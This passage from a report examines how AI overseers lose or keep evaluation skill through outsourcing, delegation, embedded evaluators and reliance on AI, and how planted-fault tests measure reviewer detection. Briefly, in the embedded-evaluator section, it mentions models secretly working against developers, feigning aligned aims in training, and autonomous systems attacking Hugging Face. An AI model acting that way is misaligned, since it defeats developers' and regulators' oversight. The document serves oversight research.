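Managers could easily have overlooked this loss, because the work they outsourced improved. In a separate analysis, Reitzig and Wagner found that companies obtained patents for a larger share of their applications when they relied more on outside lawyers. Similarly, a regulator that hires a testing laboratory might receive better test reports while its own staff become worse at noticing what a developer's safety report leaves out.

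### Forgetting and missed learning

Outsourcing could have caused the drop in two ways. A company might forget what it used to know, for example because its patent attorneys leave. Or it might keep its old knowledge but fail to learn about new technology, which over time could lead to lockout.

To look for forgetting, Reitzig and Wagner divided patents into 30 areas of technology and compared the mix of work that each company kept with the mix it outsourced. If $f_i$ lists the shares of a company's in-house filings in each area and $f_o$ does the same for its outsourced filings, the similarity of the two is

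$$\text{similarity}=\frac{f_i\cdot f_o}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_o\rVert}$$

Suppose a company files equal numbers of patents on batteries and motors and outsources half the total. If it gives outside lawyers all the motor patents and none of the battery patents, the similarity between its outsourced and in-house work is 0. If it outsources half of each, the similarity is 1, and it still has people practicing both kinds of work, which should slow forgetting. Reitzig and Wagner saw no reason why a matching mix would also prevent missed learning, because a company learns most where technology is changing fastest, regardless of what it outsources.

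Companies with matching mixes did file more oppositions. By the study's estimates, the company in the example would file about 15% fewer oppositions if it gave up motor patents entirely, but only about 8% fewer if it outsourced half of each kind. Reitzig and Wagner read this as evidence that forgetting caused at least part of the loss. They estimate the benefit of a full match at only about 7%, compared with a 27% loss from complete outsourcing, so matching is a partial remedy at best.

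The evidence for forgetting is also much weaker than the evidence for the loss itself. The benefit of matching barely reached statistical significance and was weaker in some checks. Some other measures of forgetting gave results that Reitzig and Wagner found counterintuitive. They think missed learning may also have contributed to the loss.

Still, the remedy is cheap enough for an overseer to try. A regulator that can afford to run only a fifth of its tests itself could run a fifth in each field it has to judge, such as biology and cybersecurity, and send the rest to contractors. If it instead ran all the cybersecurity tests and outsourced everything else, its biologists would soon have no recent experience of testing.

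The study has other limits. The companies chose how much to outsource, and a company that was losing interest in patents might have both outsourced its filing and stopped challenging rivals. The number of oppositions is only a proxy for how well a company spots threats, since a company that filed fewer but better-chosen oppositions would score worse.

One result, however, favors outsourcing. Companies that relied more on outside specialists for the patent oppositions themselves filed more of them. The estimated increase from outsourcing none of this work to outsourcing all of it is about 79%. This estimate uses an imprecise measure, but Reitzig and Wagner find it plausible that litigation experts help. So it may be safer for an overseer to hire experts to help challenge a developer's claims than to outsource the routine testing that teaches its own staff what to challenge.

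### Prior experience and the limits of outsourcing

Research on banks suggests that the harm from outsourcing depends on what the buyer already knows. Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used surveys and company records to study how banks adopted the internet. Banks that relied more on outsourcing did worse in the market afterwards. Weigelt argues that they had less opportunity to learn by doing, which made them less able to fit the new technology into the rest of their business. The harm was smaller for banks with experience of related earlier technology.

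Overseers with little experience of AI have the most reason to outsource evaluation, but they may also suffer most from doing so. This suggests hiring a few experienced people before signing a large evaluation contract.

Outsourcing may also help up to a point. Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), who studied outsourced research in German companies, found that innovation improved as companies outsourced more, then declined. They attributed the decline partly to the demands on managers' attention and partly to a weaker ability to combine outside knowledge with the company's own. Un and Rodríguez (2018), in *Learning from R&D outsourcing vs. learning by R&D outsourcing*, found the same pattern in the number of new products manufacturing firms launched. They argue that a company that buys too much of its component research eventually doesn't understand how the components fit together, much like Fiat with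 its dashboards.

Reitzig and Wagner, however, saw no sign that the loss accelerated at high levels of outsourcing. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Purchased research directly benefits new products, a gain that the loss of expertise can outweigh, while the patent study looked only at a later task that depended on the company's own knowledge. An overseer benefits from the contractor's report but may later judge other questions less well. Neither study shows how much evaluation an overseer can safely outsource.

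### The case for buying evaluation

For many overseers, the alternative to an outside evaluation is no evaluation. Few people know how to test the most advanced AI models, and if every hospital, bank and regulator tried to employ its own testers, most would fail. Buying evaluations also can't erode expertise that an overseer never had, whereas the patent study followed some of Europe's most active patent applicants, which had a lot of expertise to lose.

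Specialists improve by concentrating on one kind of work. In the theoretical paper *Limits to Outsourcing and the Evolutionary Perspective on Firm Boundaries*, Mahnke (2000) gives this as an old argument for outsourcing and adds that good work is easier to see and reward in a small specialist unit. An evaluator that has worked inside several AI companies can also compare them, which a single company's own safety team can't do.

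Outsiders may be more independent too. A bank's own validator who objects to a new AI agent may be holding up a project the chief executive wants. An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the bank for promotion, though it may want to be hired again.

Finally, an overseer can learn from the work it buys. Un and Rodríguez distinguish between using purchased research directly and combining it with in-house research. They found that combining the two had a negative effect on new products at low levels of outsourcing and a positive effect only at higher levels, which they attribute to the time two groups need to learn to work together. They also cite Cassiman and Veugelers, and Tsai and Wang, who found that outside research was most useful to companies that did research themselves. An overseer whose own engineers work alongside a contractor for a year may end up knowing more than before, but one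 that only receives a finished report probably won't.

The weakness in this argument is that outsourcing is hard to undo. Mahnke points out that a company with less absorptive capacity finds it harder to identify good specialist suppliers. An overseer that has lost its own evaluators may likewise be unable to tell a strong contractor from one that is merely confident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also delegate evaluation to the company it regulates, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was pointing too high.

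The FAA had long authorized manufacturers' employees to check much of their companies' work on its behalf. Under the system Boeing used from 2009, the company selected and managed these employees itself. An FAA office with a little over 40 staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later reported that the FAA had at first kept control of most of the 737 MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the plane met the rules. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing.

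During development, Boeing made the MCAS software much more powerful, increasing how far it could move the horizontal tail each time it activated from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, including at low speed. Important FAA officials did not know about the change. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel recommended a review of whether the oversight office had enough experienced engineers. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

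The FAA's engineers might have recognized the danger if they had known how MCAS had changed, so these findings don't show that the agency had lost the ability to assess flight software. Its engineers had fewer chances to learn of the changes because so much of the work was delegated, and Boeing had described MCAS as a modest modification of an existing system. In other cases the agency had both the knowledge and the expertise but did not act on them. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected.

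An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation, reporting in January 2020 that the system was effective and had contributed to aviation's very good safety record. The FAA could hardly have replaced 1,500 Boeing engineers with its own, and most of what those engineers approved caused no accidents.

Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems like MCAS. For new or unusual features of critical systems, the FAA can't delegate approval until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The last rule is the most useful for AI oversight because it identifies a part of the judgment that the regulator has to make itself before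 delegating the rest.

In 2019 the FAA also took back the task of issuing safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes, and it let Boeing resume issuing some of them only in September 2025. Changing the company's incentives was harder. An expert panel created by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that managers could still retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA, for instance through decisions about pay.

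### Evaluators inside AI companies

Leading AI developers have recently started to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These embedded evaluators are independent organizations, unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the arrangement because outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release, but a model can cause harm earlier, while a company is training it or using it internally. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the final model to catch.

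In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (*EconoTimes*, 2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) noted that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

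The team had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

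METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's access to private data revealed things that readers of Anthropic's public documents couldn't have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2," while in the private version it put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97.

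But METR could publish only part of what it had learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

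OpenAI then reached agreements with four outside assessors in November. The table summarizes the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and by the assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models would secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
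| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behavior; METR sets its own priorities within the run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
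| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns |

The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask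 to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The assessors have some protection. Under the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like METR at Anthropic, Transluce is taking no payment.

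An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it in other ways. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Both companies offered access voluntarily, so an evaluator that upset its host might not get it again. Goodfire, by contrast, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own use, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an outside check.

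Access is also useless to an evaluator that doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both independence and expertise as requirements, and the expertise includes understanding how tests can go wrong. For example, a model might pretend during training to share its developers' aims. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

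### Who learns from the evaluation

Evaluators gain the most expertise from these projects, just as outside lawyers learned from searching earlier patents. METR's staff now know how to estimate how fast research moves inside a company and which internal data are misleading. The developers learn too. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it expected the company to revise the public version in line with the review. A government that reads the published reports learns much less, because it sees neither the redacted evidence nor the failed attempts that taught the evaluators what to trust.

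In November 2026, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee would find METR's work hard to verify even if it were excellent.

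To use such a report, a government first has to judge how well the published evidence supports the conclusion. METR's main benchmark analysis found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation, unlike the second, would mean that the acceleration was partly an illusion. An official who knows how developers tune models to benchmarks could ask METR which explanation is more likely and what evidence would settle it, but one who doesn't will probably just repeat the 1.9 figure.

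The government also has to decide how to act on an evaluator's findings. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but they think the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Whether to act when a threshold is crossed but the risk is low is partly a political question, and no evaluator can answer it for the government. To decide, the government needs someone who understands what the threshold measured and how quickly the risk could grow.

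An overseer that buys evaluation from outside also has to judge the evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra, who works at METR, wants readers to be able to judge the scientific questions themselves and to have to trust evaluators only not to lie. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent full openness. Publishing more would also let independent scientists advise a government, which could then manage with a smaller staff.

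If the evidence must stay secret, a government could ask for a few of its own specialists to see the unredacted version under confidentiality rules, as bank supervisors see banks' records. It could also have some of them join the evaluation team, in a different area each time, so that they keep some experience of everything the government relies on outsiders to test. They would learn which results the evaluators trusted and which they argued about, and could use that knowledge when a developer later submits a report that no outsider has checked.

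## What happens to the overseer's skills when AI does the work

An organization that outsources its evaluations may lose the ability to do them, and so may one that keeps its staff but lets AI do most of their work. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when computers were taking over control of industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated a plant because they thought human operators were unreliable, then expected those operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something unusual has already gone wrong. But operators had built up that skill by running the plant, which the computer now did.

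Bainbridge's argument involves three different effects, which people often lump together as "deskilling":

- **Skill loss.** People who could once do the work get worse at it without practice. Their physical skills become less precise, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use.
- **Failure to acquire skill.** Newcomers never learn the work. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. The first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would not have the same skills.
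- **Complacency.** People keep the skill but stop paying attention. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

These effects call for different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes skill loss as the easiest to notice, because earlier assessments show what the person could do before, and in principle the easiest to reverse, by resuming practice. A newcomer who never learned the skill has no such record. More training may do little for someone who has the skill but isn't paying attention.

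### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced.

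In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors in Poland found at least one adenoma and how often doctors in Norway found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
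| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. In Norway, unaided detection didn't change significantly in either group. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which just about rules out a drop as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one.

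There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the Polish decline. The number of colonoscopies almost doubled between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, arguably the more important result, stayed the same. The doctors also found adenomas less often with AI in the second period than they had without it in the first, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed.

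Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies unaided, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the tool and became less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to complacency. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may be temporary, since their doctors had stopped using AI altogether before the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

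The other evidence is thin. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura's team in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors might have improved over that time anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way.

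A before-and-after comparison can also hide skill loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a better measure, the skilling effect, which in simplified notation is

$$\lambda_t = U_t(\text{used AI}) - U_t(\text{never used AI})$$

Here $U_t$ is how well people perform without help at time $t$. Suppose $U_t$ falls from 28% to 27% for doctors who use AI and rises from 28% to 31% for similar doctors who never use it. The effect of AI is then a loss of four points, although the first group's performance fell by only one. Neither colonoscopy study followed doctors who never used AI, so neither can be used to estimate $\lambda_t$.

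### Programmers learning something new

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks using Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

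Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. They ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one for the AI group. The gap was smallest on code reading, which both groups had practiced.

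Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
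| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who used AI but kept thinking about the problem learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so extra effort alone didn't help.

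The trial was also very unlike a career, since it measured about an hour of learning and the participants had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect the damage to be greater with AI agents, which require even less from the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished faster and produced more accurate games, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When the students then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from more accurate games. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

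In both groups, students who knew more web programming beforehand understood their code better. But with the agent, everyone's first version was about equally good, so an employer who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told who understood it.

The agent's users lacked, among other things, knowledge of one particular program. Bainbridge noticed something similar in industrial plants, where operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even a well-qualified person who takes over from a failing AI agent may need time to find out what it has done, and may not have that time.

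AI doesn't always harm learning, though. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 students learning to program and found that AI had no significant effect on exam results. That average is hard to interpret because three of the studies let students use AI in the exam, and the results depended strongly on whether they could. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. A tool that points at a spot and leaves the doctor to judge it may teach more than one that gives the whole answer.

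### Trying less hard

People can also do worse on their own after only a few minutes with AI, too soon for them to have forgotten much. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant that had the answers, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants mainly from the control group. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

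Participants who said they mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Again, participants chose how to use the AI. The AI group may have become used to instant answers, or may just have missed the practice the control group got. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so a professional evaluator with a reputation to protect might try harder.

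Complacency is likely to get worse as AI improves. If the AI gets 2% of its work wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 pieces a day is given about one error a day. If the error rate falls to 0.05%, the reviewer is given one about every 40 working days, and a reviewer who misses half of them catches one roughly every four months. That reviewer gets very little practice and has little reason to stay alert. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

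### Can people practice judging without doing the work?

Losing skills matters little if evaluators don't need them. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that most people no longer calculate with logarithm tables and are no worse off. A doctor can leave every risk score to a computer, but still has to know enough to notice an implausible number. On this view, people can give up many skills as long as they can still explain, challenge and revise the work they delegate. In programming, Shen and Tamkin similarly expect remembering exact commands to matter less than debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

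People have usually learned to judge work by doing it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs when AI-written code goes wrong. This is probably because its members had run into fewer errors and so had less practice fixing them.

Still, judging seems to be partly a separate skill. Zhou and colleagues found that AI models that solve easy problems equally well can differ in how well they verify answers. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two programmers who let the AI write their code and then questioned it got the highest scores. So practice at judging might be enough, if people find out what they missed. Bainbridge was more doubtful about unfamiliar problems, because learning to recognize known faults doesn't teach people to deal with unknown ones.

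The argument also assumes that people who do less of the work spend more time checking it. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported finding and fixing bugs about as much with AI as without it. But they reported reading less documentation, stepping through code less often to see how it runs, and reviewing fewer of their colleagues' changes. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. The survey relies on self-reports, but it doesn't suggest that developers are replacing practice at writing code with practice at checking it.

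An experiment could settle much of this. An organization could randomly assign its experienced evaluators either to keep doing some of the work themselves or to spend the same time checking AI's work and learning which faults they had missed. After a year or more, both groups could look for planted faults without AI's help, including kinds neither group had seen. If those who had only checked did as well, the organization could safely stop maintaining their skill at doing the work. It would need to repeat the test with newcomers who had never done the work, because experienced people might still be relying on what they learned earlier.

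### Countermeasures

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The Polish results suggest that regular unaided work may not be enough, at least against complacency, since the doctors were already doing plenty of it. Unaided work can also put patients at risk. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and in 32% to 36% without it, so every 100 unaided colonoscopies might leave polyps undetected in three to eight more patients. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not measurably drop without AI. People who evaluate AI can often practice on old cases with known answers instead, which takes staff time but puts nobody at risk.

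Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this along with other ways of making people stop and think. Compared with showing explanations, these methods reduced people's tendency to accept wrong AI advice, but people disliked the most effective ones most. The experiment measured decisions made with AI present, so it doesn't show that answering first preserves skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, provides a hint that it might. People's skill development was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves while AI was available than to how often they asked it for help.

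Asking for explanations seems to take little extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for code with an explanation took four and a half minutes longer than those who just took the code, and scored 68% instead of 39%, but this compares three people with four. A randomized trial with about a thousand high school students gives stronger evidence about how the assistant should behave. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Liu and colleagues report that a version designed to guide students partly avoided this harm. The designers changed only the tutor's instructions and safeguards, which an organization could do with its own AI tools.

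Paperwork is a less promising way to keep reviewers attentive. Plant managers used to have operators keep a log to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can probably tick a box for each AI-written report without absorbing its contents.

The person can also do the work and have the AI criticize it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. On most measures they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, although empathic communication is a very different skill from evaluating AI. A regulator could have a new employee assess a developer's safety report alone and then ask an AI what the assessment missed. This saves no time on that report, and someone experienced has to check the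 AI's criticism occasionally, or the employee may learn its mistakes.

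## Setting the level of in-house capability and testing whether it is enough

None of the studies of firms, AI judges and regulators in the earlier sections gives a general minimum headcount for an overseer, or a ratio of evaluators to systems. Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of staff for a large jurisdiction and the Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 supervisors per large bank don't reflect how many problems those people could find. An overseer can get a more useful answer by starting from the judgments it has to make and measuring how well its present staff make them:

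1. List the judgments, each narrow enough for someone to get wrong. "Is the model safe?" is too broad, but "Did the developer run this test with the safeguards off?" will do.
2. Mark those with a cheap check, such as rerunning a test.
3. For the rest, decide how many faults the overseer can afford to miss.
4. Measure what share of faults the staff find now.
5. Where the share is too low, decide whether to build the missing capability, borrow it or buy it.
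6. Measure again whenever the overseen system gets an upgrade.

The third step takes a little arithmetic. If the overseer expects $F$ faults of some kind in a typical submission and can accept missing $m$ of them on average, it has to find at least a share

$$d = 1-\frac{m}{F}$$

For example, an overseer might expect ten minor faults per submission and accept missing four, so it needs to find 60%. It might expect a fault that hides a dangerous ability in half of submissions, and accept missing one such fault in every 20 submissions. Those 20 submissions would contain about ten such faults, so it needs to find 90%. Whoever is accountable for the harm should set the tolerable number of misses, preferably before seeing how well the reviewers perform.

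Some judgments will have no known right answer to test against. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation of AI models as an unsolved problem. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model performed as well as it could on a test, the overseer should record its own ability to judge this as unknown.

### Planted-fault tests

An overseer can't work out its detection rate from real faults alone, because it doesn't know how many it missed. A planted-fault test avoids this problem because the overseer knows how many faults it planted. If the reviewers find 24 of 30, their detection rate is 80%. With only 30 faults, the 95% interval is wide, from about 63% to 90%.

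The result also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose the same reviewers find 40 real faults. If those 40 are 80% of the total, there are 50, and the reviewers missed 10. The two ends of the interval give a range of 4 to 24 missed faults.

The method comes from software engineering. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills described it in a 1972 IBM report as a way to estimate how many bugs remained in a program, which helps a team decide when to stop testing. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, says that wildlife biologists had long used the same arithmetic. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them, put them back, and count the tagged fish in the next catch.

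The fish version suggests a test that needs no planted faults. Two reviewers examine the same material without talking to each other. If one finds $t$ faults, the other finds $s$, and $c$ faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{s\,t}{c}$$

In the Air Force report's example, a program has 100 errors, and the two reviewers find 20 and 25 of them. If five errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, which is correct. With six shared errors the estimate falls to 83, and with four it rises to 125, so the estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small.

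Both versions assume that all faults are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. As slides from Colorado State University put it, "There is no such thing as an average fault," and the faults that remain late in testing are harder to find. The Air Force report warned that if some errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimate covers only the easier ones and comes out too low. If two reviewers search in different ways, their lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high. Two AI reviewers that tend to miss the same faults would produce an estimate that is too low.

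This assumption is likely to fail when the overseen system improves, because stronger systems tend to make subtler errors. In a hypothetical example, a new system makes 100 errors. Forty are as easy to find as the planted ones, and the reviewers find 80% of them, or 32. The other 60 are subtler, and the reviewers find only six. Because their measured detection rate is 80%, the reviewers take the 38 errors they found to be 80% of the total and estimate that they missed about 10, when they actually missed 62.

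The best protection is to plant faults that the new system would make. The overseer can run the system on tasks with trusted answers and put its mistakes into the test. It can also reuse faults that earlier reviewers missed. It should report the detection rates for easy and subtle faults separately. But choosing realistic faults takes expertise, so an overseer that knows very little about a field will probably write a test that is too easy.

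The number of planted faults limits what a test can show. A team that finds all 30 planted faults could still be missing almost one in ten. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of one kind of fault, a team has to find 29 out of 29, and to show that it finds at least 99%, it has to find 299 out of 299. If missing even 1% of some kind of fault would be unacceptable, the overseer is unlikely to be able to prove that human review is good enough, and should look for a cheaper check or restrict what the system may do.

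A reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted fault, so the test also needs material known to be sound. This matters especially for AI reviewers. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that AI critics caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that the same research also found that the critics reported nonexistent bugs, and that a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

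### Correcting an AI judge's count

With both kinds of error measured, an overseer can use an imperfect AI judge to estimate how often a system fails. Suppose the judge rejects a share $r$ of the system's outputs. Using the true positive and true negative rates from earlier, the real failure rate is

$$\theta=\frac{r-(1-\text{TPR})}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

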